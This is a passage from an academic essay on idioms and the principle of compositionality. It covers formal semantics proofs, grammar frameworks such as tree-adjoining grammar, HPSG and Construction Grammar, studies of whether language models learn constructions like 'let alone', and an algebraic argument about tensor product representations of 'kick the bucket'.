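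Giving words extra senses works better for "pull strings". The grammar lists the idiom's "pull" and "strings" as two additional words, and the ordinary rule and function combine them, which explains why the idiom is so flexible. But it is hard to stop the new words from combining with everything else.

Suppose the toy language has the verbs "pull" and "tie" and the nouns "strings" and "ropes". Adding a special "pull" that means "exploit" and a special "strings" that means "connections" gives three verbs and three nouns, which make nine phrases. Four are literal, one is the idiom, and four are unwanted, including those for tying connections and exploiting ropes. Westerståhl thinks this is worse than letting "kick the pail" mean "die", because a phrase like "tie connections" has no sensible meaning. He suggests making the special "pull" meaningful only with the special "strings", and vice versa.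 Working grammars have their own ways of stating such a condition. He proves that removing meanings from complex expressions preserves compositionality as long as every part of the remaining meaningful ones keeps its meaning, so none of these methods can damage it.

He concludes that idioms pose no particular problem for compositionality, and that it makes no sense to call a single phrase compositional or non-compositional. Only the semantics of a whole language can be either, because the substitution condition compares phrases with one another. So he finds it misleading of Nunberg and colleagues to call "pull strings" compositional and "kick the bucket" non-compositional. The difference they describe is real, though, and "decomposable" is a good name for it because it implies nothing about compositionality.

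The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts idioms as exceptions to the strict principle, but only by assuming that an idiom's literal and idiomatic readings have the same structure. Westerståhl drops that assumption.

### Making any meanings compositional

If idioms are this easy to accommodate, the principle of compositionality may be empty. In a language without synonyms, every assignment of meanings satisfies the substitution condition, because there are no synonyms to swap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a perverse version of French in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. This language is compositional as long as it has no synonyms.

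Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves something more general. Start with expressions that speakers build by joining two at a time, and give each expression any meaning m whatsoever. Then there is a new assignment μ, whose meanings are functions, such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

for all expressions s and t, where s.t is the result of joining them. By the first equation, applying the new meaning of s to the new meaning of t gives the new meaning of the whole. By the second, applying an expression's new meaning to the expression itself gives back its old meaning, so no information is lost.

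The trick is to make each new meaning a table with an entry for every possible combination. In Zadrozny's example, the new meaning of "high" has an entry for "wall" that gives a high wall and an entry for "seas" that gives the open sea. "Kick" would likewise have an entry for "the bucket" that gives dying and one for "the pail" that gives kicking a pail. Since an expression may combine with itself, some tables have to contain themselves, and the proof uses a version of set theory that permits this. The theorem also holds when some combinations don't exist. If a computer can list the expressions and work out the old meanings, it can also work out the new ones, so requiring meanings to be computable would not rule out the trick.

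Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, objects that this avoids the problem instead of solving it. Applied to the toy language, his objection is that "bucket" and "pail" used to have the same meaning and now have different ones, though nobody has given a reason to think they differ. He adds that if such moves are acceptable, a much simpler one is to make the new meaning of every expression the pair of the expression and its old meaning. No two expressions then mean the same, so the result is automatically compositional.

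He has similar objections to two other results. Janssen proved that any language whose sentences a computer could list has a compositional semantics with whatever meanings one likes, but the proof constructs a new grammar instead of using the language's own. Van Benthem pointed out that once someone has chosen the word meanings and the functions, the meanings of all phrases follow automatically. This keeps the existing grammar but gives no control over what the phrases mean. In the original toy language, "kick the bucket" and "kick the pail" would either both mean "die" or both mean "kick a pail", and neither is right for English.

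Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that Westerståhl has added a condition to the principle, because the definition doesn't require the new meanings to preserve earlier judgements about synonyms. They also prove that a version of the construction gives the same new meaning to any two expressions that can always replace each other without changing the meaning of the whole. "Bucket" and "pail" fail that test because of the idiom, so every compositional assignment must give them different meanings unless the grammar is changed.

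They are right about the definition, but their reply confirms that it excludes very little on its own. Compositionality is informative about English only if we also restrict what can count as a meaning or which functions can combine meanings. Westerståhl restricts the meanings by holding speakers' judgements fixed.

### Restricting the functions

Zadrozny prefers to restrict the functions, and illustrates this with numerals. A grammar can build 473 by adding a digit at the end, so that its value is ten times the earlier part plus the new digit, or 10 × 47 + 3. A different grammar adds digits at the front, so the 4 is worth 400 before a two-digit number but only 40 before a one-digit number. He proves that no polynomial, meaning a formula that only adds and multiplies, can calculate the result from the values of the two parts for numerals of every length. So if the functions have to be polynomials,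 only the grammar that adds digits at the end is compositional.

The grammar that adds digits at the front has a worse problem, because it allows numerals to start with zero. "5" and "05" have the same value, but putting a 3 in front of them gives 35 and 305. If the meaning of a numeral is its value, then swapping two parts with the same meaning changes the meaning of the whole, as it does with "bucket" and "pail". No function at all can then give the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts.

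Polynomials suit numerals, but the right restriction for verbs and nouns is less clear. Pagin and Westerståhl give a general reason for wanting simple functions. People interpret speech more or less as they hear it, and a function that is computable in principle might still take far too long to compute.

In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny measures simplicity by the length of the description. His example has 10 verbs and 100 nouns, which make a thousand phrases, all regular except "kick bucket". Lookup tables for the whole language take about 30,000 symbols. A grammar with general rules and a separate line for the idiom takes fewer than 300, of which the idiom's line accounts for 18. A short list of exceptions therefore adds little to the description. The tables are so long because they also list every regular phrase separately.

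He then redefines a compositional semantics as the shortest description that satisfies the old principle and covers as much of the language as possible. The idiom falls outside this description, so a phrase can in some sense be non-compositional after all, relative to a language. However, his description leaves out every phrase with "kick", including the 99 regular ones, and he infers that "kick" is the idiomatic word and "bucket" is not. That looks arbitrary, since leaving out "bucket" instead would have lost ten phrases rather than a hundred.

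### Plastic flowers and stuffed animals

Pitt and Katz argue in *Compositional Idioms* that some phrases are both regular and idiomatic. A stuffed animal can be a taxidermist's work, which is an animal, or a toy, which isn't. A plastic heart can pump somebody's blood or be a model in a biology class, and a plastic flower is normally an imitation. Neither "plastic" nor "flower" means "imitation", so Pitt and Katz assign that meaning to the whole phrase, just as "die" belongs to the whole of "kick the bucket". But the two words also contribute their ordinary meanings, and the pattern extends freely to plastic tulips and stuffed elephants.

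They propose that the dictionary contains a schema, "imitation X made of Y", which attaches to the noun phrase and has slots for the meanings of the two words. Y must be a material and X a physical object, which excludes phrases like "plastic fraction". If they are right, a strict role-filler representation fails even for a productive pattern, because it has no place for "imitation". Adding the schema to the representation as an extra element would solve this problem and also cover phrases that nobody has listed.

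Some of their evidence comes from names. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but if Lois Lane has a plastic Superman on her desk, it doesn't follow that she has a plastic Clark Kent. A hidden "imitation" would explain this, since a figure can imitate Superman without imitating Clark Kent.

They also consider whether listeners might infer the imitation reading because real flowers can't be plastic. They answer that real stuffed animals exist, so nothing about "stuffed animal" would prompt the inference. A taxidermist's son who hears that he will get a stuffed animal for his birthday has to choose between two meanings he already knows. But listeners can also supply a missing connection between two nouns on the spot. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "the dog spoon" can be a spoon with a picture of a dog, one that dogs have slobbered on, or one commemorating a Year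 of the Dog. Probably no one stores a schema for each of these.

The extra meaning may instead come from the noun, not the phrase. Partee, in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, takes this approach to adjectives like "fake", which seem to exclude the things their noun describes. In her analysis, the noun stretches to cover more than usual, and the adjective selects from the things it covers. If "flower" can stretch to include imitations, "plastic" can select the plastic ones, and the phrase needs no schema. Del Pinal (2015), in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, also puts the extra meaning in the noun. He divides the noun's meaning into a component that determines what the noun applies to and a component that doesn't, and phrases like "fake gun" can draw on both.

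Pitt and Katz argue against explanations based on the separate words by claiming that the imitation reading disappears in "that flower is plastic", which they say can only describe a real flower made of plastic. This seems wrong, because a guest about to water an artificial orchid could be told "those flowers are plastic", and "Are those flowers real or plastic?" is an ordinary question. Pitt, in *Reply to Kac*, treats "plastic flowers are flowers" as contradictory, but even if "flowers" can cover imitations, it can still have its narrow meaning in that sentence. "Plastic flower" is therefore doubtful evidence that a phrase can add a meaning of its own.

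### What a proof can settle

The argument from "pail" proves something about English that supports the first claim. If "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms and the same rule joins each of them to "kick", no function of the word meanings, however complicated, can give the idiomatic meaning to only one of the two phrases.

It does not support the third claim, because each of Westerståhl's extensions has a role-filler counterpart. The new atom is a larger filler, the copied rule amounts to a special pair of roles, and the extra senses are extra fillers. The same choice arises for models that represent meanings as vectors.

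A proof also cannot show which extension English speakers use, because that requires evidence about what they store and how they process it. Since idioms do not refute compositionality as such, the third claim depends on which units and functions a representation may use. Anyone defending that claim needs a reason to exclude other units and functions, for instance that nobody could learn them or apply them fast enough to follow a conversation.

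## Evidence from working grammars: how idioms and patterns with open slots are stored

Westerståhl showed how to add one idiom to a small artificial language. Linguists who write grammars explicit enough for a computer to apply have to handle many more. Abeillé and Schabes, in *Parsing Idioms in Lexicalized TAGs*, relied on a French survey that covered 8,000 frozen sentences, 20,000 frozen nouns and 6,000 frozen adverbs. With so many expressions, it matters what an idiom's entry looks like and how many entries each idiom needs.

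### One entry or several

In 1965, Noam Chomsky treated idioms as phrases that enter a sentence whole. Twenty years later, Gerald Gazdar and colleagues kept that treatment for non-decomposable idioms but split decomposable ones into separate words with special meanings. The entries below follow this division and simplify the ones in Sailer's chapter. The ending "-i" marks the idiomatic version of a word.

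```
kick the bucket
  structure:  [VP [V kick] [NP [D the] [N bucket]]]
  open slot:  subject = X
  meaning:    X dies

spill-i
  category:   verb
  open slots: subject = X, object = Y
  requires:   the noun in the object is beans-i
  meaning:    X reveals Y

beans-i
  category:   noun
  requires:   spill-i takes it as object, in the same clause
  meaning:    secret
```

Storing "kick the bucket" as a whole phrase explains why "kick the pail" cannot mean "die", since no entry contains those words, and why "bucket" has no special meaning elsewhere. A learner also has only one item to learn. But a fixed phrase doesn't allow inserted words, as in "kick the political bucket", or the passives that Bargmann found on the web.

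With separate words, most of this flexibility requires no extra rules. "Spill-i" is a verb like any other, so the ordinary passive rule applies to it, and "beans-i" takes adjectives as other nouns do. Pronouns are harder to handle. In the 1990s, Brigitte Krenn and Gregor Erbach put the label "beans-i" in the noun's index, a tag that a noun shares with any pronoun referring to it. "Them" can then carry the label too, so "spill them" meets the verb's requirement. But the same device wrongly rejects "Parky pulled the strings that got me the job". There "that" shares the index of "strings", including the idiomatic label, and only the idiomatic "pull" may combine with a word carrying that label, so "got" cannot take "that" as its subject.

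Storing an idiom as separate words risks allowing stray combinations like "tie connections". It also adds a new entry to the lexicon for every word of every idiom, without ever listing the idiom itself, a problem Sailer and Bargmann credit the linguist Jamie Findlay with pointing out. The lexicon could grow considerably, since Abeillé and Schabes note that the French verbs "prendre" ("take") and "avoir" ("have") yield thousands of idioms.

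Some grammars treat even "kick the bucket" word by word. Krenn and Erbach gave "kick" the meaning "die" and required its object to sound exactly like "the bucket". The object gets a dummy role called "nil", so it fills a grammatical position but adds no meaning. Paul Kay, Ivan Sag and Dan Flickinger (2015) likewise put all the meaning in "kick" and left "the" and "bucket" meaningless. They barred the English passive for verbs with a meaningless object. This explains why the passive of the idiom usually sounds wrong, but it rules out every such passive, even "the bucket will be kicked".

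### A phrase stored as a tree

Tree-adjoining grammar keeps the stored phrase but leaves its inside accessible. Its lexicon contains small trees, and two operations combine them. *Substitution* plugs a tree into an empty slot at the bottom edge of another tree. *Adjunction* opens a tree at an inner node and inserts another tree there. Abeillé and Schabes give the idiom the following entry, in which the arrow marks a slot:

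```
          S
        /   \
     NP↓     VP
            /  \
           V    NP
           |   /  \
      kicked  D    N
              |    |
             the  bucket
```

Putting "John" in the slot produces the idiomatic "John kicked the bucket". The literal sentence uses four trees: one for "kicked", with slots for a subject and an object; one for "bucket", with a slot for a determiner; and one each for "the" and "John". Both methods produce the same finished tree, so the grammar distinguishes them with a separate record of which trees were combined and where.

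| Reading | Main tree | What fills its slots |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | kicked | subject: John; object: bucket (determiner: the) |
| Idiomatic | kicked the bucket | subject: John |

This is Westerståhl's approach of assigning meanings to derivations, in a form that a parser can use. Each record is also a role-filler representation, because it pairs slots with the trees that fill them. The idiomatic record has one slot because dying involves one participant.

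Because the idiom is stored as a tree rather than as one long word, adjunction can insert an adjective at the node above "bucket", which gives "John kicked the proverbial bucket" with its idiomatic reading intact. To find the idiom, the parser first checks that "kicked", "the" and "bucket" occur in that order, then tries to fit the tree. "John kicked a bucket" fails the check because it lacks "the". "John kicked the man who was carrying the bucket" passes, but the tree doesn't fit, so the sentence gets only the literal reading.

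Trees can also have slots in the middle. Abeillé and Schabes report that over 15 per cent of sentence-sized idioms include a free part, as in "take something into account" or "butter would not melt in someone's mouth". A list of finished phrases could not include these, because anything might go in the slot.

In their grammar the whole tree has a single meaning. This works for "kick the bucket", but it leaves "juiciest" with nothing to describe in "spill the juiciest beans". Findlay's later version can attach parts of the meaning to parts of the tree. A sentence that Sailer and Bargmann discuss is harder to handle: "John never pulled the strings that his mother told him should be pulled". It has the idiomatic "pull" twice but "strings" only once, so one noun would have to belong to two stored trees.

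### Listing the idiom once

Sailer and Bargmann avoid this problem with an entry that states what a phrase must contain but doesn't supply the words. They build on Susanne Riehemann's 2001 dissertation, which gives each idiom one entry that lists its words and specifies how their idiomatic versions differ from the ordinary ones. The idiomatic "spill" is otherwise the same as the ordinary "spill", so it needs no entry of its own. However, her grammar has to pass a list of words up through every phrase of a sentence, and only idioms gave a reason to do that. It also requires each listed word to appear exactly once.

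The revised analysis has three parts:

1. The idiom's entry is a list that belongs to a phrase. For "spill the beans", it pairs "spill" with the meaning "reveal" and "beans" with the meaning "secret", and it specifies that the secret is the thing revealed.
2. One general rule turns ordinary words into idiomatic ones. It changes only a word's meaning and its label, and the resulting word may occur only inside a phrase whose list includes that change.
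3. A phrase with such a list must contain the listed meanings, though not necessarily the listed words.

"Beans were spilled" meets these conditions because the list doesn't fix word order. "Alex spilled them" also meets them if "them" refers to beans in an earlier sentence, because the pronoun then has the meaning "secret". "Alex told me the beans" fails because it contains "beans" but nothing with the meaning listed for "spill". The sentence about John's mother is fine because two uses of "pull" can rely on the same item in the list.

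*Gluing idioms back together*, Sailer and Bargmann's (2021) slides for a talk on the same analysis, compares the approaches on five points. Stored phrases do better at confining an idiom's words to the idiom and at keeping the lexicon small. Separate words do better with relative clauses, repeated parts and pronouns. The combined analysis gets a plus on all five, but Sailer and Bargmann end by asking whether it covers anything that separate words could not.

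That question matters for the second claim. The combined grammar stores a phrase whose parts still take part in grammar, just as the claim describes. Each converted word also carries a record of its ordinary meaning, although that meaning doesn't contribute to the meaning of the sentence. But if a grammar with separate words accepts the same sentences, the reason to prefer the combined one is economy, and speakers don't necessarily store language economically.

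### Patterns with open slots

All the entries so far contain at least two fixed words that identify the idiom. In *Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions*, Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor (1988) were more interested in idioms that consist mostly of slots. Someone could know every English word and every ordinary rule without knowing that "the more, the merrier" is possible in English. Because speakers keep making new expressions like this, she can't learn them one at a time and has to learn the *construction*, a stored pairing of a grammatical pattern with a meaning.

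| Construction | Open slots | Example fillers | Meaning that belongs to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (X A Y *let alone* B) | F: usually a negative or doubting expression; A and B: two contrasted items; X and Y: the rest of the clause | F: I doubt; X: he made; A: colonel; Y: in World War II; B: general | F applies to A, and with more force to B |
| *the* X-er, *the* Y-er | X and Y: two comparatives, with or without a clause after them | X: more; Y: merrier | the degree of X determines the degree of Y |
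| *What's* X *doing* Y? | X: a subject; Y: a place or circumstance | X: this fly; Y: in my soup | it is incongruous that X is Y |

Fillmore and colleagues write the meaning of a "let alone" sentence as

F′(X A Y) and F′(X B Y)

where F′ is the meaning of F. In the example, the speaker doubts that he made colonel in World War II, and doubts all the more that he made general in World War II. "He made" and "in World War II" occur once in the sentence but twice in its meaning. The word "and" cannot explain the added force, and neither can the ordinary meanings of "let" and "alone".

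The scale may be less rigid than this suggests. People also say things like "I don't have ten children, let alone one", where the first half does not imply the second. *An afterthought on let alone* (2015) reports that such uses are not exceedingly rare in two large corpora and argues against dismissing them as speech errors. If they are not errors, the pattern's stored meaning has to be looser than the 1988 version.

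"The more, the merrier" departs further from ordinary grammar. Both uses of "the" come from an Old English demonstrative, and no other English construction joins two phrases of this kind into a sentence. Fillmore and colleagues argue that a speaker would have to learn that English allows this form, even if a general pattern of paired phrases, as in "garbage in, garbage out", might help a listener guess the meaning.

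One of their smaller examples shows how regular an idiom can be. In "second cousin three times removed", both numbers are open slots, so the series never ends. The first number determines how far back the common ancestor is, and the second gives the difference in generations between the two relatives. English doesn't otherwise form phrases this way ("fourth chapter three ways rewritten" is not English), but anyone who knows the pattern can work out what a new member of the series means.

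"What's X doing Y?" looks the most ordinary of the three. Linglib's *What's X Doing Y?*, part of an online collection of linguistic data, contrasts "What's John doing in the kitchen?", which can be a request for information, with "What's this fly doing in my soup?", which is a complaint. Its data come from a 1999 paper by Kay and Fillmore, who attributed the sense of incongruity to the pattern as a whole. Brisard (2023), in *Spectacle and sensationalism in Construction Grammar*, objects that at least part of this sense comes from the English present progressive, which has similar meanings elsewhere. His objection is a useful check on the whole approach, because linguists have to rule out that a meaning comes from one part of a pattern before they assign it to the whole.

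### Constructions everywhere, or rules and a list

Construction Grammar, the theory that grew out of this work, extends the idea from odd patterns to the whole of grammar. Adele Goldberg's *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules* (2013) describes general knowledge of a language as a network of constructions in which specific patterns inherit properties from general ones. Even basic sentence types have their own meanings. "Mary bought John a gift" conveys that she meant John to have it, though buying something does not by itself involve a recipient. In Goldberg's account, the recipient comes from the pattern of a verb followed by two objects. The rival account uses a lexical rule to derive a second version of "buy" that has a recipient. The choice between phrase and word entries therefore also arises for ordinary, non-idiomatic sentences.

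Ray Jackendoff's Parallel Architecture also puts idioms and rules in one lexicon, but it separates form from meaning more sharply. A sentence has three structures, for sound, syntax and meaning, and a word is a stored link between a piece of each. "Kick the bucket" is a larger link that has the sounds and syntax of the ordinary words but connects the whole verb phrase to a single piece of meaning, "die". Rules are stored pieces with variables in place of words. Unlike Goldberg, who pairs every pattern with a function, Jackendoff allows some pieces of syntax to have no meaning.

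Generative grammarians traditionally reply that ordinary rules cover nearly everything and a list can cover the rest. For "let alone" this is fairly convincing. The list could include a two-word conjunction that needs a negative context and ranks the items it joins. It would be an odd conjunction, since "Shrimp and squid Moishe won't eat" is acceptable and "Shrimp let alone squid Moishe won't eat" is not, but many words have odd restrictions. "The more, the merrier" and the cousin terms are harder, because the list would have to include an arrangement of phrases or a formula with two variables. Fillmore and colleagues call such a list an "Appendix to the Grammar" and argue that it would be very large and full of productive patterns. A generative grammarian can accept all of that and keep the ordinary rules, as long as items on the list may contain variables. The two sides then disagree mainly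 about whether the ordinary rules are also constructions, which evidence from idioms cannot settle.

### Whether language models learn these patterns

Language models have no built-in list of constructions, so anything they learn about "let alone" comes from text. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on about 100 million words, roughly the amount a person encounters while growing up. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in that text. To test the form, they measured how much a change lowers the model's score for a sentence with "let alone", compared with the same sentence with "and". For example, removing the negative from "I couldn't lift the orange crate let alone the green crate" should lower the score more than removing it from the version with "and". An item counted as correct only if the model also passed with the colours swapped,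 so chance was 25 per cent.

The models scored 98.6 per cent on the need for a negative, 96.5 per cent on a restriction on moving the phrase, and 88.1 per cent on the rule that "let alone" cannot join two full clauses. The test of meaning gave a model the sentence "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" and checked whether the model favoured the continuation in which the black pair costs more. The small models scored 4.9 per cent, while GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent on the same items presented as multiple-choice questions. The small models' score is so far below chance that it probably reflects a bias towards one colour or one order, which would make a model fail one of the two versions nearly every time.

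The researchers then removed "let alone" and three related expressions from the training text and trained new models. These still scored between 91.9 and 97.6 per cent on the form tests. When the researchers instead removed every sentence with "let", or every sentence with "alone", the scores for moving the phrase and joining clauses fell to between 0 and 6 per cent. The models were evidently using what they had learned about the two words elsewhere. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of a stored construction, since models that had never seen it achieved them too. The models trained without the four expressions also penalised a shortened clause after "let alone", which English allows, on 58.1 per cent of items, compared with 37.5 per cent for the models trained on the full text.

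The colours may have made the meaning test needlessly hard, because red and black sunglasses don't suggest a scale. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, used obvious scales and tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should favour the statement that the tiny rock is easier to lift. Any model that has learned something about rocks will favour it anyway, so they counted only how much stronger the preference was than after the same sentence with "or". Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

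Nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance. Some models of about that size scored above 90 per cent, and most of the larger ones did better than chance. Every model trained on about as much text as a person encounters failed. The researchers also swapped the sizes of the rocks, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", so that the construction implies something false. Pythia-12b, which has 12 billion parameters, still shifted towards the implied statement. World knowledge alone would not produce that shift, so the pattern must have contributed a meaning.

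Copies of Pythia-12b saved at different stages of training show that it learned the form of these constructions well before the meaning, whereas Construction Grammar holds that people learn the two together. The mismatch is suggestive, but the researchers note that the form tests and meaning tests draw on different parts of grammar, so one set may just be easier.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) covers more kinds of construction. Its benchmark has 43,000 items on nine constructions, including "let alone", "the harder you work, the stronger you become" and the pattern with two objects. The task is to choose which of two statements follows, for example about who gave a gift and who received it. Three human judges, by majority vote, answered 96.65 per cent of a sample correctly. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions accurately, but open models with 70 billion parameters had trouble with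 some.

In an experiment that comes close to isolating the pattern, they replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones, in the style of "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". In an earlier study by Edward Kako, people drew the expected kinds of meaning from such sentences. Llama-3.1-70B's scores fell markedly on all four constructions but stayed slightly above chance. So most of this model's success came from familiar words and only a little from the bare pattern, although the odd-looking input may have lowered its scores in other ways.

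### What can count as a filler

All the grammars in this section use roles and fillers, but less strictly. Head-driven phrase structure grammar, the framework that Sailer and Bargmann use, describes every word and phrase as a set of named features with values, where the features are roles and the values are fillers. Like Westerståhl's extensions, the grammars allow larger fillers and extra senses. They also allow roles that exist in only one pattern, like F in "let alone" sentences, and patterns that add a meaning of their own.

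This weakens the third claim where it looked strongest, on patterns that speakers extend. A single entry with slots covers all the cousin terms, so the grammar doesn't need an endless list of phrases for them. That entry is still a set of roles with a rule for interpreting their fillers. To save the claim, someone would have to find a pattern that no finite set of such entries can describe.

Sailer describes Construction Grammar as allowing constructions of any depth and any degree of irregularity, which makes it too permissive to properly test the third claim. The combined analysis is stricter because each word inside an idiom must also satisfy the grammar's general rules for words.

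Storing more phrases can also make a representation worse. Some followers of Goldberg hold that speakers store any sequence they hear often enough, even a regular one. In *Compositionality as an Analogical Process*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2022) modeled this idea by giving a separate vector to each of 173,496 frequent combinations of two words and a role, such as "dog" as the subject of "bark". They then compared the similarities between phrase vectors with people's ratings. For adjective-noun pairs, the stored vectors had a correlation of 0.462 with the ratings, while adding the two word vectors gave 0.683. The test phrases were ordinary ones like "general principle", for which the separate words already provide most of the meaning.

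## Evidence from algebra: what tensor-based models can encode of an idiom

Adding word vectors works well for ordinary phrases like "general principle", but it cannot work for "kick the bucket". A short algebraic argument shows why, and it applies to every model that encodes a phrase as a sum with one term for each word. It also shows that such a model needs little more to handle idioms.

### Binding a word to a position

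The best-known model of this kind is the tensor product representation (TPR). Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed it in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks of the time could not properly represent structured objects such as sentences. If each filler f_i in a structure s has the role r_i, the encoding is

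T(s) = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, which gives a grid of numbers. Σ adds the grids for all the filler-role pairs.

Suppose "kick" is (2, 1), "bucket" is (1, 3), the verb role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Leaving out "the", the phrase "kick the bucket" becomes

```
kick ⊗ verb     bucket ⊗ object     kick the bucket
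   2  0              1  1                3  1
   1  0       +      3  3        =       4  3
```

The two words now share the same four numbers, but both can still be recovered. Recovering the object requires a vector whose dot product is 1 with the object role and 0 with the verb role, which here is (0, 1). Multiplying each row of the last grid by this vector, number by number, and adding up the results gives (1, 3), the vector for "bucket". The corresponding vector for the verb role is (1, -1), which gives (2, 1), the vector for "kick". Mathematicians call (0, 1) and (1, -1) the dual vectors of the roles, and Smolensky calls the procedure *unbinding*. He proves that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

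A network could also use the object role itself, (1, 1), instead of its dual. The result is (4, 7), which is twice "bucket" plus "kick", so the verb has leaked into the answer. The leak disappears if the roles are at right angles. For randomly oriented role vectors, Smolensky shows that the expected leak from one role into another is inversely proportional to the square root of their number of dimensions, so a large network can hold many roles with modest errors.

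Sentences have phrases inside phrases, and the same operation handles those by multiplying roles together. Al-Mehairi, Coecke and Lewis (2016), in *Categorical Compositional Cognition*, write out the case of a subject followed by a verb phrase that itself contains a verb and an object. With one role for a left branch and one for a right branch, "he kicked the bucket" is

he ⊗ left + kick ⊗ (left ⊗ right) + bucket ⊗ (right ⊗ right)

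where "left ⊗ right" stands for the left branch of the right branch. Each level of the tree multiplies the size of the encoding by the length of a role vector. With fillers of 300 numbers and roles of two, a word ten levels down takes 300 × 2^10, or 307,200 numbers.

Trained networks have vectors of a fixed length, and nobody has arranged their numbers into neat grids. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible version,

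E(s) = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where W is a matrix that can stretch, rotate and resize the grid, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Whether the vectors in real language models have this form is an empirical question, which experiments on those models address. What the form can hold is a question for algebra.

### Four phrases that always cancel

Take a second verb, "boot", which also means to strike with the foot, and a second noun, "pail". They make four phrases. If words are the fillers and grammatical positions are the roles, each phrase has the encoding

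E(verb, noun) = W(verb ⊗ r_V) + W(noun ⊗ r_O) + b

The first term depends only on the verb and the second only on the noun. It follows directly that

E(kick, bucket) − E(kick, pail) − E(boot, bucket) + E(boot, pail) = 0

because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The left-hand side is the *interaction contrast*, a difference of differences. It is zero when the words contribute independently, as a strict representation requires. In the worked example, let "boot" be (3, 1) and "pail" (1, 4). Changing the noun then adds 1 to both numbers in the bottom row of the grid, whichever verb comes first.

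Both papers contain a version of this fact about strings of symbols instead of idioms. Smolensky notes that if an encoding adds up one vector for each pair of symbol and position, the encodings of the four strings ax, bx, ay and by cannot be linearly independent, however the model represents the pairs. So the result comes from the addition and has little to do with the tensor product. McCoy and colleagues point out that subtracting the encoding of one list from that of another and adding that of a third must give the encoding of a fourth. They present this as a sign of how restrictive TPRs are, since an arbitrary network need not obey any such equation.

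An encoding that obeys it cannot also be a map of meanings on which "kick the bucket" lies near "die". Rearranged, the equation is

E(kick, bucket) = E(kick, pail) + E(boot, bucket) − E(boot, pail)

The three phrases on the right all describe striking a pail with the foot. Suppose each lies within 1 unit of some point that represents that meaning, and "die" lies 10 units from the same point. Then "kick the bucket" is at most 3 units from that point, and so at least 7 from "die". This position suits the literal reading but not the figurative one, which would need the phrase to lie close to "die".

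No choice of W helps, because a matrix that stretches the space to move "bucket" far from "pail" also moves "boot the bucket" just as far from "boot the pail". A model could make both "kick the bucket" and "boot the bucket" mean "die", or neither. Westerståhl's toy language had the same two options before he extended it.

### Words, senses and phrases as fillers

Decomposable idioms fail the same test. Take "pull" and "tug" as the verbs and "strings" and "cords" as the nouns. "Pull cords", "tug strings" and "tug cords" all describe the same kind of physical action, so an additive encoding places "pull strings" near them, far from the meaning "use one's connections". This happens even though the idiom's meaning divides neatly between its two words, because the encoding has to give "strings" the same contribution after "pull" as after "tug".

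The failure goes away when the fillers are senses instead of words. The figurative reading is then

exploit ⊗ r_V + connections ⊗ r_O

which is an ordinary TPR. Its contrast is still zero, now over the four combinations of "exploit" and "tug" with "connections" and "cords", and this time zero is the right answer. Exploiting cords is an odd thing to do, but its meaning does come from two independent parts.

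A TPR can also encode "kick the bucket". One option is to make the whole phrase a single filler meaning "die". Another follows the grammar of Kay, Sag and Flickinger, who gave all of the meaning to "kick" and none to "bucket". The filler for "kick" is then "die", and the filler for "bucket" is a vector of zeros, which adds nothing to the sum. If the single filler has the verb's role, both options produce the same vector, die ⊗ r_V. So two analyses that grammarians treat as rivals can be indistinguishable once a TPR has encoded their meanings. They differ only in how a system gets from the words to the fillers.

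That step now has to match the special sense of "pull" with the special sense of "strings". Gehrke and McNally quote a 1969 definition by the linguist Uriel Weinreich, in which the words of an idiom have several senses each and there is "a reciprocal contextual selection of subsenses". Reciprocal selection is the kind of interaction that the contrast measures. Putting senses into the roles moves this interaction to an earlier stage of the system without removing it.

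### A reader with a threshold

A network might also keep an additive record of which words stand where and leave the interaction that produces the idiom's meaning to a later stage, which this section calls a reader. The reader only has to detect that two conditions hold together, which a single unit with a threshold can do.

In the worked example, the grid of any phrase has entries p and q in the top row and s and t in the bottom row. The unit computes 6 − p + q − t and replaces any negative result with zero.

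| Phrase | Top row | Bottom row | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| kick the pail | 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| boot the bucket | 4, 1 | 4, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| boot the pail | 4, 1 | 5, 4 | −1 | 0 |

Before the threshold, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, as it must be for any weighted sum of the numbers in the grid. After the threshold, it is 1. If the network takes the literal meaning and adds the unit's output times the difference between "die" and that meaning, it produces "die" for one phrase and leaves the other three unchanged. It would produce "die" even when someone literally kicked a bucket. A better network would also take inputs from the context, such as a mention of a barn or a hospital.

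Transformers contain many units that behave roughly like this one, so a zero contrast in some layer of a language model is no evidence that the model hasn't learned the idiom. That layer may only encode the form of the phrase, with later layers computing its meaning. Smolensky also expected a complex reader, a network that would interpret the vector of a parsed sentence by satisfying many soft constraints at once instead of applying symbolic rules one after another.

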